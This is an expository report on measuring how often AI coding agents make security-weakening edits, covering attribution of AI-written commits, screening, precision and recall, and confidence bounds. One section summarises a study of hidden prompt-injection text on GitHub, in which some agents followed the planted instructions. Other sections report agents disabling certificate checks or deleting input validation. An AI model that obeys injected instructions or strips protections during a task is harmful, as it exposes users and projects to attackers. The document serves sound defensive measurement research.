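# Estimating and bounding rare security-relevant edits in AI-generated code

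## What an audit of rare edits tries to find out

AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that read a software project, change its files and submit the changes with little human help. An audit collects these changes and counts how many show a pattern that matters for security, such as a deleted password check. Some patterns appear in one in twenty changes. Others are so rare that a million changes contain only a handful or none, and reading a random sample, the usual way to measure frequency, doesn't work for them.

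How often agents make code less safe is still an open question. *AIDev* (2026), which presents a large public collection of changes submitted by agents, lists how often agents introduce or mitigate vulnerabilities as a topic for future research. Even a low rate is worth knowing because AI writes so much code. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept.

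### Commits, pull requests, diffs and edits

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a version-control system that stores the past states of a project. Its manual, *gitglossary(7)*, defines a commit as a single point in the Git history. Developers also use the word for the change from one point to the next, as when they say that an agent wrote a commit. A diff lists the lines removed and added between two states. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes a pull request as a proposal to merge a set of changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another. Colleagues can review and discuss the proposal before the merge.

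Commits and pull requests vary in size. One pull request may change a single line and another a hundred files, and developers can split a large change into a chain of small, dependent ones, which GitHub calls stacked pull requests. An audit therefore needs a smaller unit. From here on, an edit means one contiguous change to one file. An agent that renames a function in three files and changes a setting in a fourth has made at least four edits, perhaps all in one commit.

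Counting findings rather than affected pull requests can change an audit's result a good deal, because security problems cluster. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, ran Semgrep, a static analyser (a program that matches patterns against source code without running it), on 675 pull requests by AI agents. It reported 853 new findings in only 104 of the pull requests, and 109 of those findings were in a single pull request. The number of findings was therefore about eight times the number of affected pull requests.

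### Weakening, strengthening and merely touching

An edit is security-relevant when it involves a protection, which is any code that keeps people from reading, changing or using what they should not. The edit may weaken the protection (deleting the password check), strengthen it (limiting the number of password attempts), or change its code without changing what it does (renaming the variable that holds the password). An audit has to state which of these it counts, and readers of published figures have to check, because the count often covers different edits than they expect.

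Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, searched 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and confirmed 1,293 (3.85%) as security-related. They counted a pull request only if its primary intent was to prevent, mitigate, detect or remediate a vulnerability or risk. The 3.85% therefore measures how often agents do security work, not how often they weaken security. An edit that disables a protection to get a failing connection to work would normally not be counted, because it was meant to fix the connection.

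Edits meant to improve security can also weaken it. Rabbi and colleagues scanned 675 pull requests, chosen from the same 33,596 because they concerned security, and 104 of them (15.4%) introduced at least one Semgrep finding. A finding is an alert that may be false, so 15.4% is not a rate of real damage. *SecProbe* (2026), an evaluation of coding agents on security vulnerabilities, describes a program that confined file requests to the permitted folder but still let unauthorized callers fetch the files. One protection was stronger, but the code remained open to misuse. Whether such an edit counts as a case depends on whether the audit defines a case by what the edit changed or by the state in which it left the code.

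A net count of vulnerabilities hides both the ones added and the ones removed. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), a study of what it calls silent pull requests by AI agents, found that 98.53% of them caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities, but that figure includes any pull request that removed one vulnerability and added another. Baumann and colleagues counted introductions and fixes separately. In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, commits introduced 0.47 Semgrep findings per 1,000 added lines and fixed 0.08. Only the rate of introduction matters for an audit of weakening, because a repair in one file does not restore a protection lost in another.

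### From collected changes to a bounded rate

Auditors collect AI-written changes, screen them, have people judge the ones the screen selects, divide the number of confirmed cases by a suitable total, and put a bound on the resulting rate. Each step can introduce its own error, which later steps rarely correct.

Collecting AI-written changes requires attribution, which means deciding whether an AI system wrote a change. The evidence is mostly self-declared, such as a bot account, a label or a credit line in the commit message. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in commits that public security advisories cite. Their automatic search linked 498 advisories to agents, but they dropped 29 of them because people's names had matched the names of tools, such as Claude. AI-written code that carries no trace is a harder problem than these false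 matches, because nothing draws an auditor's attention to it.

A screen is an automatic filter that selects, or flags, edits for people to read. Siddiq and colleagues searched titles and descriptions for keywords such as "vulnerability", "token" and "patch", which flagged 2,598 of the 33,596 pull requests. A screen can flag harmless edits, which lowers its precision, the share of flagged edits that are cases. It can also miss real cases, which lowers its recall, the share of all cases that it flags. For example, if 100 edits contain 10 cases and a screen flags 20 edits, 5 of them cases, its precision is 5 out of 20, or 25%, and its recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%.

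Precision is easier to measure than recall because it only requires reading the flagged edits. Siddiq and colleagues reported a precision of 49.8%. Recall requires the total number of security-related edits, including those nobody has read. They did not inspect the unflagged pull requests and treated them as unrelated to security, because they expected a broad keyword list to miss comparatively few. That may be right, but they did not measure it. Rabbi and colleagues applied a different word list to the same collection, flagged 1,047 pull requests and kept 675, which is 2.0% of the total, compared with 3.85% for Siddiq and colleagues. The two audits used different word lists, definitions and checking methods, and together these differences made one estimate almost twice the other.

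**Adjudicating.** A person uses a written rule to decide whether each flagged edit is a case. Readers can wrongly accept or reject an edit, and with six cases in total, one changed verdict moves the result by a sixth. Rabbi and colleagues used a language model for this step, then labelled a sample of the pull requests it had kept. That check can reveal wrong acceptances but not wrong rejections, which would be among the 372 pull requests the model rejected.

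To calculate a prevalence, the auditor divides the count of cases by the number of units in a stated population. Errors come from applying the result to a different population. In the audit by Siddiq and colleagues, 3.85% of the 33,596 pull requests were security-related, but that figure describes neither OpenAI's Codex nor Claude Code. The share was 1.3% among the 21,799 pull requests from Codex and 14.6% among the 459 from Claude Code.

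An audit also tries to bound the rate of security-relevant edits, because the edits it collects are only a sample, and another month's edits from the same systems would have included a somewhat different number of cases. Suppose an auditor reads ten edits at random and finds no security-relevant ones. The true rate could still be above zero. If a quarter of all edits were security-relevant, an auditor reading ten would still find none about 6 times in 100. An upper confidence bound is the highest rate that the data leave reasonably open, and for no cases in ten edits it is about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. The confidence level describes how the method performs over many audits, in which at least 95% of the bounds would be at or above the true rate. The bound accounts only for sampling chance and does not correct for wrongly attributed edits or a screen that misses half the cases.

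### An invented example

A hypothetical audit illustrates these steps with fixed numbers. It looks for edits that weaken security by turning off TLS certificate checking in non-test code.

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts traffic between a program and a server, for instance when a web address begins with "https". Encryption is of little use if the program is connected to the wrong server, so the server presents a certificate, a file that ties its hostname to a cryptographic key and is signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that the program's maker trusts. Before sending anything confidential, the program checks that the signatures lead back to such an authority, that the certificate is in date, and that the name on it matches the intended server. Without these checks, the program will set up an encrypted connection with any server. An attacker who controls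 the Wi-Fi in a café can then present their own certificate, read or alter the traffic, and pass it on to the real server. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, lists improper certificate validation and improper hostname checks among developers' mistakes with security functions.

In Requests, a widely used Python library for web traffic, a developer can turn off certificate checks by adding `verify=False`. There is often a legitimate reason to do so, since a test server tends to have a certificate that no authority has signed, and the setting stops the resulting error. It becomes harmful when it stays in the code after testing. *An Application Package Configuration Approach to Mitigating Android SSL Vulnerabilities* (2014) reported that 1,889 of a group of 3,302 Android apps contained code that bypassed verification. Only 129 of the 1,889 used certificates that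 needed special handling, and the study attributed the bypass code in the others to debugging that developers had not fully removed. The invented audit therefore excludes test code.

*Okara* (2026) describes complete bypassing of certificate checks as still widespread among the vulnerable Android apps it examined, alongside partial checks, such as code that checks a certificate's dates but ignores who signed it. The pattern can still be rare among edits, because these figures count apps, and each app is built from many edits, with a single insecure one enough to make the whole app vulnerable.

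The invented corpus looks like this:

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| AI-written edits in the corpus | 1,000,000 |
| Pull requests that contain them | 100,000 |
| Repositories (separate projects) | 2,000 |
| Edits that touch network client code | 20,000 |
| Edits that the screen flags, all within those 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Cases that readers confirm | 6 |
| Pull requests with at least one case | 5 |
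| Repositories with at least one case | 4 |

An edit is an opportunity if the pattern could have occurred in it. Edits to network client code, which opens connections to other machines, are opportunities, but a spelling correction in a help text is not. Of the 2,000 edits the screen flagged, 6 were cases, a precision of 0.3%, so readers discard more than 300 edits for every case they find. The screen's recall is unknown because nobody has read the other 998,000 edits.

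### Why rarity forces auditors to screen

An auditor could skip screening, draw 1,000 edits at random, and read them all carefully, without relying on a keyword list. This would work well enough for the kind of pull request that Siddiq and colleagues counted, because at a rate of 3.85%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 38.

Random sampling fails in the invented corpus. If the six confirmed cases are the only ones, a random sample of 1,000 edits has a 99.4% chance of containing none of them. With sixty cases, the chance would still be 94%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six, the auditor would have to read about 393,000 edits, which would take about 13,000 hours at two minutes each. Reading the 2,000 flagged edits at the same rate takes 67 hours. Sampling only from the 20,000 edits to network client code is better, but a random 1,000 of those would still miss all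 six nearly three times in four.

Auditors first screen the code with a filter, and then see only the edits it flags. A filter that searches for `verify=False` will miss a hand-written function that accepts every certificate, although the effect on the user is the same. If the filter flags nothing, the corpus may be clean or the filter may be too narrow, and auditors can't tell which from the empty list.

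*From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) reports running its security review tool, PRGuard, on a filtered selection of changes from real projects, to limit labor-intensive human checking to a short list. This process uncovered twelve previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in five widely used projects. Because of the filtering, the paper claims only that the tool can discover real flaws, and does not estimate its recall or what it would find in arbitrary pull requests.

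If the readers and the attribution were right, the six cases in the example likewise establish reachability, meaning that an AI system can produce the pattern at all, and give a lower bound on the number of cases in the corpus. An upper bound has to allow for cases that the screen missed. These are among the 998,000 unflagged edits, where a random sample of a thousand is again very likely to contain none.

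## Showing that a pattern can occur and showing how often it does

One confirmed case shows that an AI system can write a pattern, but showing how often it does so requires a count of cases and a total to divide it by. Reports on AI-written code often fail to separate the two claims, partly because a single experiment can supply evidence for both.

### Reachability and prevalence

Reachability here means that an AI system can produce a pattern under stated conditions: the model, the instructions it received, the code it could read and the tools it could use. A single genuine case proves reachability under the conditions in which it arose, provided the AI system, not a person, wrote the edit. Prevalence is the share of units in a stated population that are cases. The six confirmed cases in the invented audit show that the prevalence in that corpus is at least 6 per million edits.

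A small formula connects the two. Suppose we sort all the edits that AI systems make in ordinary use by the situation in which they made them. For each situation, let *w* be its share of all edits and *r* the chance that an edit made in it is a case. The prevalence is then

*p* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃ + …

A pattern is reachable if at least one *r* is above zero. Showing this doesn't establish how large that *r* or its *w* is. For example, an agent might turn off certificate checking half the time when a connection fails and the user demands a quick fix (*r* = 0.5). If only one edit in 100,000 is made in that situation (*w* = 0.00001), it adds 5 cases per million edits to the prevalence.

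### Code-path reachability

In security tools, "reachability" means something else, namely whether a running program, or an attacker's input, can get to a given piece of code. This report calls that code-path reachability. Developers mostly use it to reduce false alarms. *FIKA* (2026), a paper on the technique, describes the analysis as determining whether a program can reach the vulnerable functions in the outside libraries it depends on.

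Whether an edit shows that an agent can produce a pattern is separate from whether an attacker can exploit the edit. If an agent writes a function that skips certificate checks and nothing ever calls it, the edit still counts as a case and proves that the agent can produce the pattern, although no attacker can exploit it for now. A flawed function that a person wrote years ago may run a thousand times a day and provide no evidence about AI systems.

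A tool's report that a flagged edit is unreachable can be badly wrong, so it is not a safe reason to drop the edit. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, used a code analyser called Joern to map which functions call which in two Python programs. In asciinema, the map contained no path from the program's starting points to 123 of its 134 functions, but 113 of those 123 executed when the researchers ran the program. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions executed. Five security findings lay in functions marked unreachable, and all five functions ran.

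Most of the gaps came from calls that are hard to recognise in the source text, for example because the program stores a function or class in a variable and calls it later. Restoring just four links made 50 of asciinema's 113 functions reachable on the map. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski studied two programs in which Joern's map and a hand-made one disagreed, so their results are not error rates for Python programs in general. The gaps are still a good reason to keep code-path verdicts out of the count of cases, and to record them separately if the audit needs them.

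### Two inferences that fail

People often argue from an example to a frequency. Written out in full, the argument needs four steps:

1. An AI system produced the pattern in some situation.
2. AI systems are often in that situation in ordinary use.
3. When they are, they often produce the pattern.
4. So the pattern is common in ordinary use.

A demonstration supports only step 1. Step 2 is a claim about *w* and step 3 is a claim about *r*, and both usually go unstated. A tester who tries 500 prompts and publishes the one that worked has proved that the pattern can occur, but readers who see only the successful prompt will overestimate *r*.

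The opposite mistake goes from an empty audit to an impossibility:

1. An audit found no case among the edits it covered.
2. It would have recognised any case that was there.
3. If AI systems could produce the pattern at all, those edits would have contained a case.
4. So AI systems cannot produce the pattern.

Step 2 assumes perfect recall and perfect readers. Even if step 2 is true, step 3 is false for rare patterns. If one edit in a million shows the pattern, a random sample of a million edits still has a 37% chance of containing none. The corpus may also omit the relevant situations. A public corpus, for example, omits work inside companies. A count of zero therefore supports only an upper confidence bound on the rate in the sampled population.

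Ruling out a pattern requires an argument about how the system works. For example, if a project automatically rejects every change that contains the text `verify=False`, no agent can get that text merged while the rule is in force, but this rules out only that exact text.

### Rates from constructed tests

Most published figures on insecure AI-written code come from tests whose tasks researchers wrote or selected. A rate from such a test measures prevalence among the test's own tasks, and the test's designers chose the *w*s in the formula. The rate applies to ordinary use only if the tasks, instructions and surrounding code resemble what developers give their agents.

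Some findings come with no rate. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, had language models revise small programs ten times in a row. In one case, a model asked to "simplify the code" deleted a function that validated user input before it reached a database. The program still built its database queries safely, so two static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, reported no new vulnerability. But the edit had removed a layer of protection, so an audit that defines a case by what an edit changed would count it.

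The deletion that Chen and colleagues present as a representative example shows that the pattern can occur, even under an innocent-sounding request, but they don't say how often it happened. When one of the models worked without safeguards, 12.5% of its ten-round chains ended with more hidden security weaknesses than they started with, according to a second language model that reviewed the code. That figure doesn't measure how often such deletions occur, because it covers many kinds of weakness and its unit is a chain of ten revisions. The whole experiment used 24 starting programs, from which the researchers made 288 chains by varying the model and the type of request.

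Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) went further in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by measuring how a rate changes with one condition. To test whether agents copy security flaws from the code around them, they ran the same tasks in different surroundings. In 96 of the tasks, an agent had to write the server side of a web application in a project that already contained unrelated applications. On average, the share of solutions that were both correct and secure was 3.4 percentage points lower when those applications were insecure than when there were none, and 4.4 points higher when they were secure.

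The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. The researchers blanked out code at the site of a known memory-safety flaw (a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not) and asked the agent to fill it in. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version of the task and insecure in the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced code that compiled and withstood a known exploit in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, the gap averaged 35.4 percentage points and ranged from 25 to 49.

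This is strong evidence that insecure surroundings cause insecure code, because the task stayed the same. It is much weaker evidence of how often agents copy flaws in practice. Sun and colleagues built their 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks from a collection of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. They kept the 804 whose repair touched a single function, then the 253 of those with similar code elsewhere in the project, reviewed about 50 of these by hand and used 20. This selection makes sense for an experiment on copying, but most ordinary tasks don't involve the location of a known flaw with a matching flaw nearby, and nobody has measured how many do.

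Even within the experiment, the rate depended on the wording of the request. The gap grew to 39–55 points when the prompt told agents to follow the project's existing style, and shrank to 11–32 points when it warned them about existing bugs or asked for secure code. Applying the figures to ordinary use would also require knowing how developers phrase their requests.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) reported that about 40% of the programs GitHub's Copilot wrote for the study were vulnerable. The researchers had chosen scenarios in which a security mistake was possible, so the figure does not describe Copilot's output as a whole. It also concerns a tool that completed code as the user typed, using a model several generations old.

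A more recent figure looks similar. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) reports that about 44% of code-generation tasks resulted in a known vulnerability. Veracode sells code-scanning tools, so it has a commercial interest in a high number, and it used its own static analyser to classify outputs as vulnerable. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes the 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four types of weakness. In each, a model completes a function from a comment that describes it, and the function can be written securely or insecurely.

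The 44% thus applies to functions where a model could make one of four mistakes. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the summer report, adds that the tests used raw models with no security instructions, rather than agents or production set-ups with further tools and human review. Yet the spring update, from an almost identical result, claims that nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known vulnerabilities when nobody gives security guidance. This again infers a frequency from cases that don't represent all code, though here the evidence is a percentage rather than a single example. Most code has no place for any of the four mistakes. If one function in 50 did, and models failed on those 44% of the time, the rate over all functions would be 0.9%.

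The average pass rate also depends on the mix of tasks. In the summer report, models avoided SQL injection (user input that the database executes as a command) in 83% of the tasks that tested for it, but avoided log injection (user input that forges entries in a program's log) in only 12%. On a test with nine SQL tasks for every log task, the same models would have a pass rate of about 76%. Weighting all four types equally gives 49%, lower than the 56% that Veracode reports as its average, so the published average must use some other weighting.

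The definition of a case can affect a rate as much as the choice of tasks. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, studied language models that repeatedly repaired configuration files for cloud services. They called it a regression when a security check that had passed before a repair failed after it. Of 5,968 runs, 13.8% contained a regression under a broad definition and 3.3% under a strict one. The difference comes from files with several resources. If two storage areas are encrypted and a repair leaves one of them unencrypted, only the broad definition counts it. Agyekum and Santos consider 3.3% the defensible rate and most of the rest artefacts of measurement, but they acknowledge that the strict definition can miss genuine losses. Under either definition, the models can undo a protection while repairing something else, but the estimated prevalence differs by a factor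 of about four.

### Hidden text on GitHub, measured both ways

Few studies both measure how often something happens in ordinary use and test whether it can work. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) does both for a related problem. On GitHub, AI agents read bug reports, requests and comments that anyone with an account can post. Some of these contain text that the website doesn't show to people but that an agent receives in full. An attacker can use this hidden text for prompt injection, planting instructions in material that a model reads in the hope that the model will follow them. The study examined text written for agents rather than edits written by them, but the logic of the two measurements is the same for edits.

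The researchers scanned a combined 142.7 million issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments, as well as the introductory pages of two million projects. After automatic filtering, they individually reviewed the remaining 5,251 issues, pull requests and comments and confirmed 43 attacks, or one for every 3.3 million scanned. A language model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 as attacks, but the reviewers confirmed only 32 of those. It had labelled the other 11 attacks as something else. Relying on the model's labels without human review would have put the rate at one in 140,000, about 24 times too high.

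One in 3.3 million is the prevalence among all posted items, whether or not any agent read them. Nakibly and Babo point out that this is a lower bound because they looked only for hidden text, not instructions in plain view, and their human reviewers never saw attacks that the automatic filters had missed.

To find out whether the attacks could work, the researchers replayed all 43 offline against five current models. Each model acted as the targeted agent, using simulated tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, followed the planted instructions wholly or partly in 8 of the 43 replays (19%), while the other four models never followed them. No model did what the attacker wanted when the hidden text was removed, so the text caused the behavior.

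The replays show that at least one current model will act on text that real people have posted. The 19% rate comes from one model's single response to each of 43 attacks, with instructions that only approximate those of the targeted projects. Nakibly and Babo say the results show that the attacks are more than theoretical but do not predict how often they succeed in practice. No attack succeeded against the other four models, but this does not prove them immune, since zero successes in 43 attempts are compatible with a true rate of almost 7%.

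The two rates are more useful separately than multiplied together. Their product, one in 3.3 million times 19%, is about one in 18 million. This would be the chance that a random item on GitHub successfully attacks an agent only if an agent read every item, every such agent ran on the small model, and the real set-ups behaved like the replays. None of these conditions is known to hold, and some are certainly false. Attacks can be rare despite the alarming success rate, but a project that runs a susceptible model and attracts attackers could still face a serious risk.

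### Rate times volume

Those who put reachability first have a good reply to the charge that they dwell on curiosities. AI systems produce so much code that even a tiny rate yields real cases. The expected number of cases is simply the rate times the volume:

expected cases = *p* × *N*

where *N* is the number of edits. If edits are independent of one another, the chance of at least one case is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At the invented audit's confirmed rate of 6 per million, this gives:

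| Number of edits | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 100,000,000 | 600 | practically 100% |

A company that tests an agent on 1,000 edits will almost certainly see no cases of the pattern, but it should expect hundreds in 100 million edits at the same underlying rate.

The GitHub study allows a check against real counts. Its most complete part covers all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, which included 32 attacks, or one in 3.0 million. At that rate, we would expect about ten attacks among September's 29.4 million items, but there were four. One reason is that a single account posted 11 of the 32 on one day in June. Without those, the rate falls to one in 4.5 million and the expected number for September to between six and seven. The multiplication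 still gives a valid long-run average when attacks cluster like this, but any single month is a poor guide to that average. Clusters also make the formula for "at least one" unreliable, because it assumes that cases are independent.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) treats the same problem for language models in general. It assigns each query a probability of producing an unwanted behaviour, which a tester can estimate by running the query many times. If these probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance that *n* queries produce the behaviour at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). This approaches certainty as *n* grows, even if each probability is small. A limited test can therefore miss a behaviour that will appear after release, even when the test queries are typical of real ones.

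Jones and colleagues propose extrapolating. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities in a test, fit a line to how the highest probability rises with the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in real use. In their tests on requests for dangerous information, they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They warn that the results depend heavily on which few queries happen to be at the top. The method also requires access to the model and the queries, so an auditor who has only finished edits, one per request and usually without the request itself, can't estimate these probabilities.

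The second part of the reply concerns adversaries. Prevalence is an average over ordinary use, but an attacker looks for the situation with the highest *r* in the formula and brings it about on purpose, so it hardly matters how small its *w* was before. Sun and colleagues did not test deliberately planted flaws, but they note that someone who planted insecure code for agents to imitate would exploit the same mechanism.

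The attacks on GitHub fit this description. Nineteen of the 43 were aimed at projects of six large technology companies, and nine mentioned internal details of the targeted agent that the attacker could have learned only by studying the project. Four were in one project, Google's Gemini CLI. GitHub numbers a project's items in sequence, and the latest of the four was number 28,901, so the rate in that project was at least one in about 7,200. This is more than 400 times the overall rate of one in 3.3 million. The project is an extreme case, since it stands out because attackers chose it, but its maintainers would have badly underestimated their risk if they had relied on the overall rate.

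Both parts of the reply, however, need more than evidence that the pattern can occur. A large volume of edits makes a rare pattern matter only if the rate isn't too small, and showing that the rate is above zero doesn't limit how small it could be. At one case in a trillion edits, a billion edits would yield 0.001 expected cases. Someone who argues from volume therefore needs at least a rough estimate of the rate, which requires measuring prevalence. The argument from adversaries needs evidence that an attacker can create the dangerous situation and would gain from the result. For a disabled certificate check, this includes evidence that the code path is reachable and that the attacker can get a position on the network between the program and its server.

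### What each kind of finding justifies

Showing that a pattern can occur is enough to justify a simple safeguard, even if no one knows how often it occurs. Once a single agent has turned off certificate checking in production code, a team has reason to add an automatic test that blocks `verify=False` outside test folders, because the test takes little effort and one missed case could be serious. Eight successful replays are also reason enough to follow Nakibly and Babo's recommendation that agents which read strangers' messages should hold no passwords and no permissions they don't need.

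A team needs to measure how often a pattern occurs in work like its own to decide which of two agents is safer, whether a new model is an improvement, or whether reviewers should spend their time on certificate checks. Striking examples can't settle these questions, because a determined tester can find such examples for every agent.

Measuring prevalence also shows what else a safeguard would block. Removing all hidden text before agents read it stopped every attack in the replays, but it would also disable legitimate messages, which a test of reachability alone would not reveal. Of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI systems that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments, only 43 were attacks, while two thirds were messages that projects use to coordinate their own agents. The researchers therefore advise projects to filter by author, removing what outsiders hide and keeping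 what the project's own members and programs write.

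## Which AI-written code a corpus contains

A prevalence describes the edits in a corpus, and a corpus of AI-written code includes only edits that someone can tell an AI system wrote. Git doesn't record whether code is AI-written. Each commit stores a free-text message and an author's name and email address, which the person or tool making the commit fills in. Auditors therefore rely on traces that tools happen to leave, and each kind of trace identifies a different part of the AI-written code.

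### Traces in a project's history

Khosravani and Mockus (2026) ran the widest search so far, a census reported in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They used World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories.

Some agents commit under their own bot accounts, and matches on these accounts are almost never wrong. Khosravani and Mockus checked 92 matches by hand in each of two snapshots of the archive and found no errors. But a bot-account search misses every commit that an agent makes under a developer's name. In the October 2025 snapshot, it found 28,154 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the bot-account search alone had found 3.3% of the commits identified.

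Most of the other commits carried a trailer, a line in a fixed format at the end of the commit message, such as `Co-authored-by: Claude`. Trailers are optional. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that Claude Code lets users replace the credit with any text, and that Cursor, another agent, lets them switch it off. Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases, so the number of Copilot trailers can jump even if nobody has changed how they work. Trailers can also disappear when a project squashes a pull request, merging its commits into a single new one with a new message.

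A message search can also match people who share an agent's name. Segal and colleagues removed 29 false matches from their security advisories, all from two contributors named Devin, one of whom accounted for 28. In the census, Khosravani and Mockus checked samples of the message matches and found that 75% were correct in the 2025 snapshot and 90.5% in the 2026 snapshot. These samples mix several agents, so they don't show the error rate for Claude Code alone. But even if a quarter of Claude Code's message matches were wrong, the bot-account search would still have found less than 5% of its commits.

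Khosravani and Mockus call their total a lower bound because there may be traces they didn't search for. This holds only if the commits they missed outnumber the false matches, which seems likely, though they could not check it.

Configuration files are the weakest evidence about individual edits. Many agents read a file of standing instructions from the project, such as `CLAUDE.md`, and its presence suggests that someone there uses the agent. Such a file can reveal tools that leave no other trace. In the December 2024 snapshot, 28,909 projects had a Cursor file, but the census found no commits that credited Cursor. However, the file doesn't show which edits the agent wrote, or whether anyone ran the agent. Of 21,078 projects with a Claude file in the 2026 snapshot, 63.6% also had a commit that credited Claude. The others may have used Claude without crediting it, or may not have used it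 at all. An auditor who counted every edit in projects with these files as AI-written would include much human work.

### Touched by an agent or written by one

Even a correct match shows only that an agent took part. Khosravani and Mockus examined 146 commits that their message search had correctly linked to an agent, and judged that a person had written 7 of them (4.8%) and credited the agent as co-author. That rate may not hold for all 850,157 commits. They advise treating message matches as "agent-touched" rather than fully AI-authored.

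It may also be too low, because they judged each commit by its message and its project, neither of which shows who wrote a given line. Recorded sessions suggest that mixed authorship is common. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues found that person and agent both contributed to the committed code in 34% of sessions. In another 25%, the person wrote all the committed code and used the agent for tasks such as explaining code or running Git commands. An agent that only ran the commit command could have added its trailer to code a person wrote.

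Mistakes about who wrote an edit matter most when cases are few. If a developer typed `verify=False` in all six cases of the hypothetical audit and the agent only committed the edits, the audit has not even shown reachability. An auditor should check the origin of every confirmed case, for example by asking the developers or looking for a session log, since checking six edits takes little time.

### Comments that credit a tool

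Before agents could commit code, developers pasted AI-written code from a chat window, and some added a comment to say so. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub for these comments in February 2024. They combined six words (by, with, use, used, using, from) with the names of four tools, as in "by ChatGPT", and got 82,413 hits. After removing duplicates, documents, very small files and files in languages their analyser couldn't read, they kept the 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

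In 586 of the 7,703 files, the phrase was not in a comment. In nearly half of these, it was in an import statement, which loads outside code and in these languages often contains the word "from". Removing the 586 left 7,117 files. Comments can also mislead, because "using ChatGPT" might describe what a program does rather than who wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe inspected samples to choose search terms that avoided this, but they give no error rate for the final set.

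A comment also rarely marks where the AI-written part ends. Schreiber and Tippe counted everything from the comment onwards as AI-generated. The first security-relevant finding came a median of 43 lines and a mean of 121 lines after the nearest comment. If a comment referred only to the ten-line function below it, this rule would still attribute to the tool a flaw that a person wrote further down the file.

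The method misses developers who paste AI-written code without crediting the AI tool. Schreiber and Tippe suspect that those who do give credit are more often students, less experienced developers or people who document their work with unusual care. Some of these groups could produce more flaws than other developers and some fewer, so the net effect on the rate of flaws is unclear.

### Session logs

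A session log records an agent's work as it happens, so it doesn't depend on anyone crediting the agent afterwards. The developers in *SWE-chat* installed a tool from Entire.io that saves each session and links it to the resulting commit, noting which lines came from the agent and which from the person. Among the methods described here, this comes closest to attributing individual edits. It can still misattribute lines when the person and agent change the same file at the same time. It also compares lines literally, so agent code that a person moves and rewrites may count as deleted. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 recorded deletions by hand. In 92 the code was gone, and in the other 8 the commit contained similar code.

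The main drawback is incomplete coverage. Logs exist only for people who install the tool and publish the results. If a developer abandons the agent's work, the log never reaches the public repository, so some of the worst sessions are missing. Logging can also be sporadic. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) reports that half of the 205 repositories in the first release of *SWE-chat* had eight recorded sessions or fewer, and 17.6% had just one.

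### Recognising agents by their style

If AI-written changes had a recognisable style, auditors could find them even when the commits didn't credit an AI. Horikawa and colleagues tested this on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established public projects. They used accounts and commit trailers to identify commits by five AI agents, deleted those traces, and trained classifiers to tell the agents' commits from human ones in projects the classifiers had not seen.

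The best classifiers scored well on the usual measure, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.859. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits in the test, or about 59 in every 1,000. At its chosen threshold, the most precise classifier would flag 88 of those 1,000, of which 29 would be by agents and 59 by humans. Its precision was 33% and its recall 50%. Some of the flagged "human" commits may be AI-written, since "human" here means only that nobody found a trace of an agent, but the study doesn't show how many.

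The classifiers mostly detected wordy commit messages. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared only commits of similar size from the same project, language and month, the AUC of one of the best classifiers fell from 0.860 to 0.600 for Claude Code. When they left Claude Code out of the training data, the classifier's AUC on that agent's commits was 0.524, barely better than chance.

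Performance also changed over time. One classifier, trained on commits from June 2025 and not retrained, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The dip coincided with a period when fewer Copilot messages contained Copilot's standard phrases.

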